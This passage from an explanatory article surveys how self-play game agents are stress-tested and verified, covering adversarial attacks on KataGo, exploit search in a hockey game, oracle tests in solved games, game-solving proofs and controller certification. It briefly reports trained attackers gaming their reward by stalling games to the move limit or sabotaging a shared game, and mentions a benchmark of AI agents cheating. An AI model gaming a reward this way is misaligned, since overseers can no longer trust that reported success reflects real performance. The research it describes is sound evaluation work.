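Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since two copies that misjudge cyclic groups in the same way have no reason to attack them. Wu agrees that these groups are rare in self-play, while ordinary races to capture groups are common enough for the network to learn them well. This would explain how the gap arose and why separately trained programs share it, but not why practice failed to close it.

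The network may also represent the board poorly. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, which completed or broke a ring. The difference was concentrated in a few channels of one layer, and training on cyclic positions had changed the same channels. This suggests where the error occurs, but not why.

The transformer result is evidence against convolution being the only cause. Representation could still be a problem, since a deeper transformer or another design might do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) proposes a network that mixes convolutional and transformer blocks. Tseng and colleagues report that, on a set of cyclic positions, this hybrid was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable.

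A third possibility is that KataGo has encountered too few kinds of ring. Wu lists some of the ways rings differ: their size, the safety of the group inside, the number of free points around each group, and whether one ring contains another. These combine into an enormous number of cases. The nine-round defender played many games against cyclic attackers, but each attacker mostly used a narrow pattern, so the rings varied little.

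Some evidence supports this explanation. Training against a fixed attack takes little compute and works well, and one later attacker had to build almost the same shape every time, which may mean that few openings were left. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely. But if every variant needs its own examples, the underlying problem is still weak generalisation. The gap probably arose from self-play and persisted because of weak generalisation. To learn how much additional variety would help, someone would have to train an agent on a far wider range of rings and then test it on new ones.

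### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

In May 2024, after those experiments, KataGo began releasing larger convolutional networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack. It has since released transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, a notice from AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports that the transformer networks are significantly stronger at about the same speed and misread fewer complicated fights.

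These new networks are stronger in ordinary fights, but that doesn't show whether they can handle rings. Tseng and colleagues' result is a reason to doubt that they can, though the transformer in that study was trained with little more than 1 percent of the compute used for the KataGo network from May 2024. Finding out would require training a new attacker against the new networks.

The older design is also still in use. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents cheat, uses a recent version of KataGo with the same type of network that lost to the gift attack.

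The KataGo project publishes large collections of analysed openings for the much smaller 9×9 board. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) notes that most of the lines KataGo evaluated as drawn remained stable in the latest version, but its evaluations of some side variations changed greatly. KataGo's evaluations are therefore less settled away from the main lines, even on a small board.

### What a failed attack shows

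When an attacker fails, the developer learns that one training method, from one starting point and with one budget, did not find a winning strategy. The gift attacker won 0 of 200 games against the May 2024 network, which puts its win rate below about 1.5 percent by the rule of three. That bound does not apply to other attackers, and the next one beat the same network most of the time.

Attackers can also fail for a long time and then succeed suddenly. The original cyclic attacker made little progress for several hundred processor-days before it found a strategy that worked when KataGo used a lot of search. Other attackers get stuck, as in rounds 5, 6 and 8 of the nine-round experiment, where they did poorly whenever the defender used 16 or more simulations. A developer who stopped at one of those rounds might have declared its defender safe, but the attacker from round 9 later beat all three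 defenders.

Tseng and colleagues define an agent's robustness much as Timbers and colleagues proposed, as the least compute that any method would need to train an attacker that reaches a given win rate without using more search than the agent. Nobody can try every method, so each successful attack gives only an upper limit on robustness. For a win rate of 50 percent, that limit is never above 100 percent of the agent's own training compute, because repeating the agent's training would produce an equal opponent. The 467 percent in the table is therefore weak evidence of vulnerability by this measure. Most of that compute went into the original attacker, though, and the further training against the transformer took only about 73 percent of the transformer's training compute.

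A useful report of an attack, whether it succeeds or fails, should therefore include:

- the compute for the whole attack, with the part spent on this particular agent given separately
- the network the attacker started from and the stages of its training
- win rates at several levels of search for the agent, and the attacker's own level of search
- the number of attackers and how many different strategies they found
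- the number of test games

Such a report would list three attackers for the nine-round defender at 4,096 simulations. The first used 5 percent of the defender's compute and won 4 percent of games, and the second used 9 percent and won 5 percent. The third used 26 percent and won 59 percent, and without it the defender would look nearly safe.

Someone also has to look at the games the attacker plays. While training the gift attacker, Tseng and colleagues noticed that it was dragging out many games to the move limit, where the program scored the unfinished board. They began counting these games as losses and later increased the penalty, and the stalling stopped.

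In games where both players can lose, an attacker may succeed without finding any weakness. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a coin-collecting game in which the attacker reduced every agent's reward to zero by refusing to collect coins. The paper's method prevents this sabotage and still finds weaknesses.

### Finding many exploits in a hockey game

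According to Wu, an attacker usually finds one or two flaws, somewhat arbitrarily, then concentrates on them and misses many others. One answer is MADRID, a method in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) that searches directly for a varied set of situations an agent handles badly, without training an attacker.

Another answer is to train a series of attackers and stop rewarding the strategies that earlier ones found. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues did this at Electronic Arts in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), using a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. Human testers normally spend hours looking for ways to exploit the computer-controlled goalie, and must repeat the work whenever the game changes. The attackers had the same task of beating a fixed opponent, although the study did not involve self-play.

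The attacker controlled one forward against the goalie and had roughly the same controls as a human player, with limited reaction speed. The researchers first trained 20 attackers independently. Nine ended up using a snapshot from the left, and the other eleven used a backhand from the right. Repeating the training is an inefficient way to find other exploits when a few strategies work best. If each run has a 1 percent chance of ending in some other exploit, all 20 runs will miss it 82 percent of the time.

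The RAID method describes a strategy by the type of shot and the puck's average position over 100 goals. Later attackers get no reward for scoring with the same type of shot from within two metres of that position. The developers chose this distance, and testers can change it without knowing anything about machine learning. RAID discards strategies that score less than 10 percent of the time.

In ten rounds, which took 14 hours on one computer, RAID found both of the earlier strategies and eight more. By the time the researchers first showed their results to the development team, human testers had already found exploits matching six of the strategies. In a longer run of 30 rounds, 19 strategies passed the 10 percent threshold, but only three came from the last 11 rounds. That decline suggested further searching would find few new strategies, at least with this way of telling strategies apart.

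The definition of a strategy had gaps too. Some attackers learned to score without shooting, which the program at first failed to record. Another attacker shot from two places, depending on where it started, so about a third of its shots fell outside the two-metre circle. Later attackers could still earn rewards for repeating those shots.

Two runs with different random starts found mostly similar strategies, but each also found some that the other missed. Fuchs and colleagues therefore warn that an exploit's absence from a new run doesn't prove that a fix worked. Replaying the old attacker isn't reliable either, because a small change in the goalie's behaviour can make the attacker fail without removing the weakness. Testers still have to try the old exploit by hand.

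## Testing trained agents on games with known solutions

A trained attacker finds some of an agent's mistakes, but a developer can't tell from its games how many others remain. In a game small enough to solve, the developer can count the mistakes with an *oracle*, a solver or table that gives the provably correct value or move for a position. The developer can also check whether coverage measures, such as the number of visits, would have predicted where the mistakes are.

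### How an oracle test works

1. Train the agent by self-play as usual, without the oracle, and log how often each position occurs.
2. Sample some positions from the agent's own games and others from games of random legal moves.
3. In each position, compare the agent's move and its estimate of the result with the oracle's.
4. Group the positions by number of visits and plot the error against that number.

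A low visit count is a useful warning if the agent's errors are mostly in positions that training rarely reached. If the agent also makes errors in positions it has visited thousands of times, visits alone are weak evidence that it has learned.

A move is a mistake if it worsens the result the player could have forced. In the notation used earlier, a correct move m satisfies −V(p·m) = V(p), and a mistake makes the left side smaller. The error of a value estimate is again its squared difference from the true result, so it ranges from 0 to 4.

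Random play produces many positions that arise only after both sides have blundered, so an agent's mistakes in those positions may not matter if it only has to protect its own result.

### Tic-tac-toe

In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023), Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues trained AlphaZero on 500,000 games of tic-tac-toe. The game has a few thousand positions, so they could check every one. The agent soon learned to draw against a perfect opponent, but its value estimates were often wrong, and the errors were largest in positions it had rarely or never visited.

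When the researchers measured how well the estimates generalised, the average error was 1.44. A network that called every position a draw would have had an error of at most 1. In about 4 percent of all positions the error was above 3, which means the network confidently predicted a win in a lost position or a loss in a won one.

In many positions the network chose a winning move while predicting a loss. An agent that searches may play perfectly despite such errors, so search can hide them, as Grupen also notes in the dissertation *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023). A developer should therefore test the network both with and without search.

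Grupen and colleagues also trained an agent whose games began from random legal positions, so that it visited every position many times. Errors above 3 almost disappeared. This agent's network had the same design as the original agent's, so the original network must have been able to represent the correct values, and its errors came mainly from too few visits to some positions.

Random starts can't provide this kind of coverage in larger games. Grupen and colleagues trained a Connect Four agent on 7.5 million games. To find positions it misjudged, they then had it play 100,000 games against itself, always choosing the move it considered worst. They found 52,768 different endgame positions with an error above 1. They didn't report how many positions they checked, so this count doesn't give an error rate, and an agent playing normally would reach few of these positions.

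### Connect Four and Chomp

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) tested AlphaZero's moves in Connect Four and Chomp. Chomp starts with a rectangle of squares. Players take turns choosing a square and removing it along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top-left square loses.

The experiment compared the standard agent with one trained using an additional loss term. Whenever the oracle could label a position from self-play, this term rewarded the network for giving high probability to the oracle's best moves. The table shows the results for 60 games per setting and for a small sample of positions reached by random moves.

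| Game | Agent | Games without error | Best moves in its own games | Best moves from random starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Standard | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 58.9% (33 of 56) |
| Connect Four | Oracle-trained | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 76.8% (43 of 56) |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Standard | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 50% (17 of 34) |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Oracle-trained | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 100% (34 of 34) |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Standard | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 40% (14 of 35) |
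| Chomp, 10×11 | Oracle-trained | 60 of 60 | 100% | 82.9% (29 of 35) |

The standard agent did worse from random starts in all three settings, as one would expect if it had learned mainly the positions that occur in its own games. But the samples are small. With 33 correct moves out of 56, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 71 percent. The evidence is clearer for the oracle-trained agent on the 10×11 board, which made no mistakes in its own 60 games but missed the best move in 6 of the 35 other positions.

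A lack of visits can't explain all the errors. Only one of the 110 possible opening moves wins on the 10×11 board, and the standard agent did not play it in any of the 60 games. Yet it had visited the opening position more than any other, because every training game began there.

Kong and colleagues suspect that self-play gave the agent poor information about which moves were good. In the standard agent's Connect Four games, 14 percent of the positions that were lost with perfect play led to a win for the side that should have lost, because the opponent also made mistakes. A network trained on such results learns the wrong values, however often it sees the positions. The improvement from oracle training fits this explanation, but the experiment doesn't rule out others, such as too little search.

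The Connect Four figures also overstate how badly the agent played. The oracle ranks the fastest win and the slowest loss highest, so a slower win counts as an error. In one 39-move game that Kong and colleagues list in full, the standard agent missed the oracle's best moves eight times, but only five of those errors changed the result under perfect play.

The training runs were also short, at 7,000 games for Chomp or 14,000 for Connect Four, and the researchers repeated each one with only three random seeds. By contrast, Neumann and Gros report that their largest Connect Four networks approach optimal play. The error rates in the table therefore describe lightly trained agents and are weak evidence of what self-play can eventually achieve.

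### Why square Chomp boards were easy

The standard agent played perfectly in the sample games that Kong and colleagues list for 9×9 and 10×10 boards. It used a winning strategy for the first player on square boards. It took the square diagonally next to the top-left corner, which left one row and one column of equal length, and then copied each of the opponent's moves on the other side.

On the 9×9 board, only 81 of the game's 48,620 positions can follow that first move. An agent can therefore play perfectly from the start even if it has learned almost nothing about the other positions.

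In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) call a player a *champion* if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an *expert* if it finds the best move in every position. These terms roughly match the earlier distinction between weak and strong solutions. Wins from the starting position are evidence that an agent is a champion, but developers need to test it from other positions to show that it is an expert.

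### Chess endgames

Chess is unsolved, but researchers have computed perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. These *endgame tables* let researchers test a strong program on part of a large game. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) used them to test Leela Chess Zero in nine types of endgame, on every position where a wrong move could change the result. The study compared a network from early in training with a strong one.

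Combining their counts for the six endgames with four pieces, about 20.6 million positions in all, gives the following mistake rates:

| Network | Without search | With 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 10% | 0.8% |
| Strong | 0.23% | 0.003% |

With search, the strong network made 714 mistakes, or about one in 29,000 positions. In the three endgames with three pieces, it made none.

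In the endgame with a queen against a rook, the remaining mistakes were more frequent in drawn positions, which made up only 3.4 percent of those tested. Without search, the strong network made mistakes in 2 percent of the drawn positions, compared with 0.15 percent of the winning ones. Haque (2021), in a thesis also called *On the Road to Perfection?*, grouped positions by their distance to forced mate. The network's accuracy depended more on the number of positions in a group than on the distance to mate.

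That fits with Neumann and Gros's finding that networks are less accurate in rare positions, but the evidence is indirect because Haque and colleagues counted positions in the endgame tables, not visits in Leela's training games, and the two may differ. They suggest counting the training data as a next step.

Search corrected every mistake in positions close to mate but left some in positions further from it. In a few positions, a short search replaced a correct move with a wrong one because the network misjudged the positions that followed. In one of these, the program needed about 2,700 simulations to settle on the winning pawn move that the network had preferred before the search.

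### Nim and the parity problem

Nim is played with several heaps of counters. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is an *impartial game*, meaning both players always have the same moves available. Chomp is also impartial, but chess is not.

A simple rule solves Nim. When the heap sizes are written in binary, one above another, the player to move loses against perfect play if every column contains an even number of ones. Otherwise, that player can win by making the number of ones in every column even.

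Suppose the heaps contain 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 counters. In binary, the first four are 001, 011, 101 and 101. Only the middle column has an odd number of ones, so the last heap must become 010, which is 2. The winning move is to take 7 counters from the heap of 9.

Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style agent on Nim. In one position, its network assigned a 97.4 percent probability to taking 8 counters, which is a losing move. The search runs few simulations of moves with a low probability, so it tried the winning move only about nine times in more than four million simulations.

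The network got worse as the number of heaps grew:

| Heaps | Positions | How often the network predicted the right winner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50%, the same as guessing |

More heaps also mean more positions to visit, so these figures alone don't show why the agent failed. To separate the possible causes, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a lookup table and repeated the training on five heaps. A table can't generalise, so what it stores about a position comes only from visits to that position. The agent with the table chose the right move in about 80 percent of positions, roughly twice as often as the agent with the network. The training games therefore contained enough information for much better play, but the network failed to learn it.

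Zhou and Riis also changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps and could take counters only from those. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the same kind of network learned it within ten rounds of training. They conclude that the difficulty lies in *parity*, whether a number is odd or even. The comparison supports this less strongly than it seems to, because "always take one" is easier to learn in every respect, not only in avoiding parity.

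### Can the network represent the rule?

An agent may fail because its network can't represent the right strategy or because training doesn't find it. In a finite game, a large enough network can always represent perfect play, since it can store a separate answer for every position. The practical question is whether a network of reasonable size can too.

Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, proved that a restricted class of shallow networks can't play Nim perfectly on some large boards. The proof covers only networks with limits on the precision of their weights and the number of steps they can compute, and ordinary networks don't necessarily have these limits.

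A network's capacity to represent correct play isn't the obstacle on small boards. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, 2026), a language model wrote every weight of a network directly from the rules, without any training. The resulting network for Nim chose a correct move in every reachable position on its board.

The same method worked badly in two chess endgames. The networks found an immediate checkmate in 85 and 100 percent of cases, but succeeded in only 0.6 and 9 percent of full games against an opponent. An opponent that used the same evaluation but looked one move ahead for each side beat the handwritten network in every game. Some strategies can be computed in a single pass through a small network, but others need search or a lot of memory.

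Even perfect training data may not be enough to teach a network the winning rule for Nim. Riis gave a network a million correctly labelled examples from Nim with 20 heaps, and it still chose the right move only rarely. A lack of exploration or wrong labels can't explain this failure. More examples would hardly help, since there are about 10²⁴ such boards and the network would still have to learn the rule to handle the ones it hadn't seen.

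A second network learned the task when Riis also showed it the board from before the opponent's last move. In these examples every count had been even before that move, so the network only had to find what had changed and make every count even again. Kong and colleagues similarly showed a Chomp network the three most recent boards, but this didn't help. A move in Chomp can remove a large part of the board, so the answer is harder to find by comparing two boards.

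These experiments suggest that different failures need different remedies. The tic-tac-toe agent needed more varied starting positions, the Chomp agent needed better information about positions it already visited, and the Nim agent needed a network or an input that made the rule easier to learn. A developer who knows only that an agent makes mistakes can't tell which remedy to try, but an oracle makes it possible to compare them.

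### From small games to large ones

Results on Nim probably overstate the difficulty of most positions in chess and Go. Zhou and Riis point out that covering part of a Nim board makes it impossible to tell who is winning, whereas part of a chess or Go board usually gives some indication. But large games also contain positions where one detail decides who wins, such as the Go positions with rings of stones in which KataGo was defeated.

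Zhou and Riis constructed a chess position that works like a small game of Nim. Leela's network gave the highest probability, 50 percent, to a losing move, but its search found the winning one after a few simulations. In another position, from a game against Stockfish, Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves even after examining more than a million positions.

Error rates from small games don't transfer directly, because they depend on the amount of training, the size of the network and the choice of positions. Even within chess endgames, they change with the number of pieces. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) tested a version of Leela weaker than the best available. Without search, it made mistakes in about 0.1 percent of positions with three pieces, 0.9 percent with four and 1.7 percent with five. The types of endgame also differed between these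 groups, so the number of pieces may not be the only cause. Still, the trend is a reason not to assume that a good result with four pieces holds for a full board.

Endgame tables cover only the last stage of the game. A chess program could pass every test with seven pieces and still have a serious weakness in the middlegame, where there is no table to check its moves against.

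## Proving correctness over the whole relevant region

Endgame tables don't cover the starting position, so guaranteeing a result from there requires a proof. Researchers have proved such results for games with far more positions than a computer could visit, which is possible because most positions don't affect the result.

### How a proof skips most of the game

Suppose a game lasts eight moves, four by each player, with ten legal moves on each turn. If every sequence of moves leads to a different final position, there are 10⁸, or 100 million, final positions.

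To prove that the first player can win, a program needs one good move at each of that player's turns, but it has to deal with every reply by the opponent. In a game of eight turns with 10 possible moves at each, the proof therefore has 1 × 10 × 1 × 10 × 1 × 10 × 1 × 10 = 10,000 final positions. The other 99.99 million of the 100 million possible sequences contain a move the first player would not make, so their outcomes don't affect the proof. With b moves per turn and d turns, the work grows as b^(d/2) instead of b^d.

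Showing that a game is a draw requires two proofs, one that the first player can avoid losing and one that the second player can. Each proof has 10,000 final positions. They share only the final position reached when both players follow their strategies, so the total is 19,999.

These numbers assume that the program always tries a good move first. The standard method, *alpha–beta search*, keeps track of the result each side can already secure and abandons a move as soon as one reply shows that it can't improve on that result. If the program tries the moves in a bad order, it may have to examine nearly all 100 million final positions.

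A trained network can help here by reducing the work of the search, and its bad guesses only add time. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) describes a program that solved small Go boards using a simple learned model to estimate which positions are wins. The search was 2.8 times smaller with this model than with a hand-designed estimate. The model can't make the answer wrong, because the program decides a position only by proof.

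### Checkers and Othello

Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, proved that checkers, a game with about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, is a draw. They worked from both ends of the game:

1. Working backwards from the end, they computed the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces. This gave 39 trillion results, which they compressed into 237 gigabytes.
2. Working forwards from the start, a manager program stored the proof so far and chose which positions to examine next.
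3. Two solver programs searched those positions, using the endgame results wherever a line of play reached them.

The stored part of the proof has about 10 million positions, and each represents a search of roughly 10 million more, so the forward search examined about 10¹⁴ positions. With the endgame results included, that is still only about one position in four million.

The opening shows how much a proof can leave out. Black moves first and has seven possible moves. For one of them, Schaeffer and colleagues showed that one of White's replies leads to a draw and the other six are no better for White. For Black's other six moves, they only had to show that Black can't win, not whether each move draws or loses.

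Takizawa (2023) proved in *Othello is Solved* that Othello on the full 8×8 board, which has about 10²⁸ positions, is also a draw. Takizawa listed the 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, treating symmetrical ones as the same, and estimated their results with a strong Othello program called Edax. An algorithm then selected 2,587 of these positions that would be enough to prove the game a draw if Edax's estimates for them were correct.

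To prove those predictions, Edax solved about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, searching each to the end of the game. When a result contradicted an estimate, the algorithm added more positions to solve. In total, the search covered 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions, less than one in a billion of the positions in the game.

Much of this work went into positions estimated to be clearly won for one side. Some of them took a long time to solve, and Takizawa suspects that Edax makes systematic errors in positions that rarely occur in real games. A network trained by self-play could have the same weakness. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 percent in many games that it lost to the cyclic attack, so a developer can't use a network's high estimate as a reason to skip part of a proof.

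Both results are weak solutions. The program never loses from the starting position, whichever side it plays, but it may fail to win after its opponent blunders.

### The price of a best reply to every mistake

A semi-strong solution guarantees the best reply to any mistake by the opponent. According to Takizawa's analysis, with ideal move ordering, the number of positions grows as d · b^(d/2) for branching factor b and game length d, so the extra work is at most a factor on the order of the game's length.

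For the eight-move game, Takizawa's formulas give 396,001 final positions. Of these, 19,999 can arise when at least one side plays the chosen best moves. The other 376,002 are included because, after a mistake, finding one adequate move is no longer enough. The program must also show that none of the other nine moves is better.

Takizawa then counted positions in two real games, using a 6×6 board for Othello.

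| Positions | 6×6 Othello | Connect Four |
|---|---|---|
| Weak solution | 1.34 billion | 96 million |
| Semi-strong solution | 43.0 billion | 499 million |
| – kept for play | 97 million | 342 million |
| – needed only for the proof | 42.9 billion | 157 million |
| All reachable positions | More than 4.4 trillion | 4.53 trillion |

The semi-strong solution of 6×6 Othello required 32 times as many positions as the weak one. Takizawa also tried to list every reachable position, but ran out of storage after listing those with up to 25 discs on the 36-square board. That partial list had more than 100 times as many positions as the semi-strong solution. In Connect Four, the semi-strong solution was about five times as large as the weak one and about 1/9,000 the size of the full set of reachable positions.

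These counts understate the computing work. The Othello figures leave out the extra searches that decided which move to try first. The Connect Four program ordered its moves using the correct results from an existing strong solution, so its figures describe an ideal case. The standard for a best move also differed between the games. In Othello it had to achieve the largest possible margin, whereas in Connect Four any winning move counted.

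### Playing from a solution and checking it

Takizawa distinguishes two products of such a computation. The *solution artifact* is a table where a program can look up a position's value and best move. The *proof certificate* is the additional information that lets someone else verify the table. It can be a record of the extra positions, a log of the proof, or a program that repeats the missing searches.

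In 6×6 Othello, the artifact contains 0.23 percent of the positions in the semi-strong solution. It includes a complete strategy for each side, so anyone can use it to check the value of the starting position. A score is proven to be that value if the first player's strategy guarantees at least that score and the second player's strategy prevents the first player from getting more.

The artifact alone can't show that each stored move is the best reply to a mistake. The other 42.9 billion positions are needed to rule out the moves that the table omits. Takizawa has published the Othello artifact in a 138.4-gigabyte release.

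A full proof can be too large to store. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that the whole checkers proof would take many tens of terabytes, so they saved only the top of the tree. When a user follows a line beyond the stored part, a solver recomputes the rest, which takes about two minutes per search.

All these proofs concern strategies found by a solver, not agents trained by self-play. To prove that a trained agent never loses, a developer could follow the agent's move at each of its turns and try every reply by the opponent. The agent would always have to choose the same move in a given position. In the eight-move game, this check would involve 10,000 final positions, and the developer could train the agent on any losses found.

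In full-size Othello, with about ten moves per turn and 58 turns, the same check could involve up to 10²⁹ lines of play. Checking each position only once, even if several lines lead to it, would reduce this number. The developer could also let a solver take over from the agent late in the game, so the check would only have to follow the agent's moves up to that point.

### Certifying a controller in a continuous world

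In continuous control, researchers can sometimes prove a guarantee for the trained network itself. A drone's state consists of numbers such as position, angle and speed, so even a small region contains infinitely many states. A proof is still possible because nearby states behave similarly, which is not true of nearby positions in Go.

The proof usually relies on a function V that assigns a number to each state. A *Lyapunov function* is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like the height of a ball above the bottom of a bowl. If V falls along every path the controlled system can take, a system that starts in the region where V is below a certain level stays there and moves towards the target. A *barrier function* is low in the starting states and high in the unsafe ones, and the proof shows that the system can't cross from low to high.

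Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, use a related function for systems with random noise. To prove that the system reaches its target without first entering an unsafe state, with probability at least ρ, they need a function V that is never negative and satisfies three conditions:

- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
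- V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state.
- Until the system reaches the target, V falls on average at every step from any state where it is below 1/(1 − ρ).

If ρ is 0.99, V would have to rise from at most 1 to at least 100 before the system became unsafe. The probability of this is at most 1 percent. A higher probability would make the average value of V exceed 1, which is impossible because V starts at 1 or less and falls on average.

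A second neural network represents V. To check the third condition everywhere, the verifier divides the region into cells and tests the centre of each one:

expected V after the next step < lowest V in the cell − τK

Here τ is the size of the cell, and K is the most the left side can change per unit of distance. The safety margin τK extends the result from the centre to the whole cell.

If a cell fails only because of the margin, the verifier splits it into smaller cells. If the condition is false at the cell's centre, the verifier returns that state as a counterexample, and further training adjusts both V and the controller. The check therefore identifies states that need more training, which a visit count does not.

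Suppose the test at a centre passes by 0.5 before the margin is subtracted, and K is 10. The condition then holds within a distance of 0.05. Covering a region one unit wide takes ten cells in one dimension, at least a million in six dimensions and at least a trillion in twelve. This growth is the main reason computing requirements limit the method.

A strict safety requirement also requires smaller cells. For a probability of 99.9999 percent, V must rise from 1 to a million between the starting states and the unsafe ones, so it must be very steep somewhere, which makes K large. Badings and colleagues use the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to about 14. They also calculate tighter limits on how fast the networks' outputs can change. With both improvements, they verified guarantees as high as 99.9999 percent.

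*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) certifies a controller for a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. The drone's state has six dimensions: two position coordinates, an angle, and the speed at which each of these changes. The verifier bounds how fast the slopes of the networks change, so it can use larger cells, and it checks many cells at once on a graphics processor.

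The guarantee allows for disturbances such as wind, up to a known strength. V must decrease under every disturbance within that limit, much as a proof for a game must cover every reply by the opponent. Because the wind never stops, the drone may not settle exactly on the target, but the proof shows it will end up near the target and stay there.

Training a controller for a larger system can be easier than proving it correct. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports a working controller for a drone flying in 3D space, which has a twelve-dimensional state, but verification was difficult even for systems with six-dimensional states. For a drone moving in a plane, the verifier proved that the system stays inside a certain region, while tests supported the rest of the claim.

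A verifier that runs out of time may still certify a smaller region. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) reports verification times between 110 seconds and about an hour on a laptop. In two of its three cases, the verified levels of V were 84 and 90 percent of the level at which sampled states first ran into a constraint. In the third, a quadrotor, the figure was about a tenth, because the next level needed more cells than the budget allowed. The controller may work well outside the certified region, but the proof does not guarantee it.

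### What a proof still assumes

A proof applies only to the rules the program used. Kharma and Schintke found that on a 4×7 Go board, perfect play gives Black a win by 12 points if players may never recreate an earlier board. An earlier solution used simplified rules, under which Black captures everything and wins by 28. Both results are correct under their own rules. Under the stricter rule, White can deviate from the earlier solution's best line after Black's 25th move, and Black then wins by only 3 points because the rule forbids a crucial recapture.

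The two sets of rules gave the same value on almost every other board that Kharma and Schintke could compare. A developer who tested a few boards might therefore not discover that an agent trained and certified under one set of rules could lose points under the other.

In continuous control, the rules are replaced by equations of motion, which are usually approximate. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a test problem in which a neural network trained to imitate a planar drone replaces the drone's equations. This simplifies verification, but the proof is about the imitation. To apply it to the drone, a developer also needs a limit on the difference between the two. Wei and colleagues' allowance for disturbances can cover a small enough difference.

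The program that does the checking must also be correct. In *Formal Verification of Minimax Algorithms*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2025) used proof-checking software to examine two common versions of alpha–beta search that stop at a fixed depth and store results for reuse. They proved one correct, but found a case where no consistent set of searched positions justified the other's answer. Errors like this are hard to find by testing because they depend on which results the program stored earlier.

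The Othello proof relies on Edax in this way. In the forum thread *Othello is solved (weakly)* (2023), Edax's author, Richard Delorme, reviewed and approved Takizawa's changes to the program. He was "pretty sure" that its endgame solver was correct because he had tested it on thousands of positions, which is good evidence but weaker than a proof. Schaeffer similarly told the reporter Kenneth Chang that the checkers result was a computational proof, not a formal mathematical one.

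Hardware can fail too. Kharma and Schintke cite reports that a few processor cores in every several thousand machines silently produce wrong results. To test how much such errors matter, they reversed the winner in 28,623 stored results while their program solved test positions, and only one reversal changed a final answer. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise argued that a single error deep in the checkers proof would almost certainly not affect the result.

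This is reassuring about isolated, random errors, but a bug is more dangerous because it can produce the same error in every similar position. Rerunning the program on another machine can expose a hardware fault but will repeat any bugs. An independent checker could catch those bugs if it had a certificate to check. Kharma and Schintke have published their program and the commands for every run, but not certificates, because nobody has yet found a way to write one for a game in which a move's legality depends on the game's whole history.

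## Self-play in driving, robotics and language models

A proof about Othello can cover every reply because the rules determine which moves are legal. Nobody can list every traffic situation, every way a robot might fall, or every task people might give a language model. Developers in these fields run self-play inside a simulator or a task generator, so the agent encounters only situations that program can produce. If a driving simulator contains no roadworks, the agent never practises driving through them, however long it trains.

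Most of the people a car shares the road with want to avoid a crash as much as its passengers do. They are neither copies of the car's policy nor adversaries computing a best response to it. Exploitability is a poor measure for driving because an opponent who only wants to harm the car can ram it, and almost no way of driving protects against that.

### 1.6 billion kilometres among copies

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy trained at Apple on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated traffic, or about 9,500 years of driving. The simulator, Gigaflow, places up to 150 agents at random on one of eight maps and gives each a random destination. A single neural network controls all the agents, including trucks, cyclists and pedestrians.

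The variety comes mainly from the rewards. Each agent gets its own random weights for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, stopping at red lights and so on. Some agents therefore drive cautiously, others run red lights, and a few drive against traffic. An agent knows its own weights but not its neighbours', so it has to cope with drivers it can't predict.

The eight maps contain only 136 kilometres of road, so the agents drove each kilometre about 12 million times on average during training. A count of places visited would have reached 100 percent early in training. The situations that matter are unusual arrangements of traffic, and these became a smaller share of the data as the agents learned to drive in an orderly way. The researchers therefore discarded up to 80 percent of the samples, keeping those where the chosen action was clearly better or worse than expected.

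The researchers tested the policy on three benchmarks without further training, and it beat the best specialised program on each. CARLA uses long routes with hand-designed incidents, while nuPlan and Waymax use short scenes from recordings of real traffic. In 44,097 Waymax scenes, the policy had 187 collisions. The researchers reviewed all 187 and judged that five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. In about 56 percent of the collisions, a simulated vehicle made the crash unavoidable, for example by swerving into the policy's car. In about 42 percent, the policy's car was already in a collision when the scene began, typically with a pedestrian.

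In a separate long test, the policy drove for an average of 17.5 years, or more than three million kilometres, between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. But all the other vehicles in the test ran the same policy, with its reward weights set for safety, and the researchers had reduced the random noise in the vehicles' movements. The figure therefore measures how safely the policy drives among careful copies of itself and, like a missing mass estimated from self-play games, doesn't carry over to encounters with other kinds of agents.

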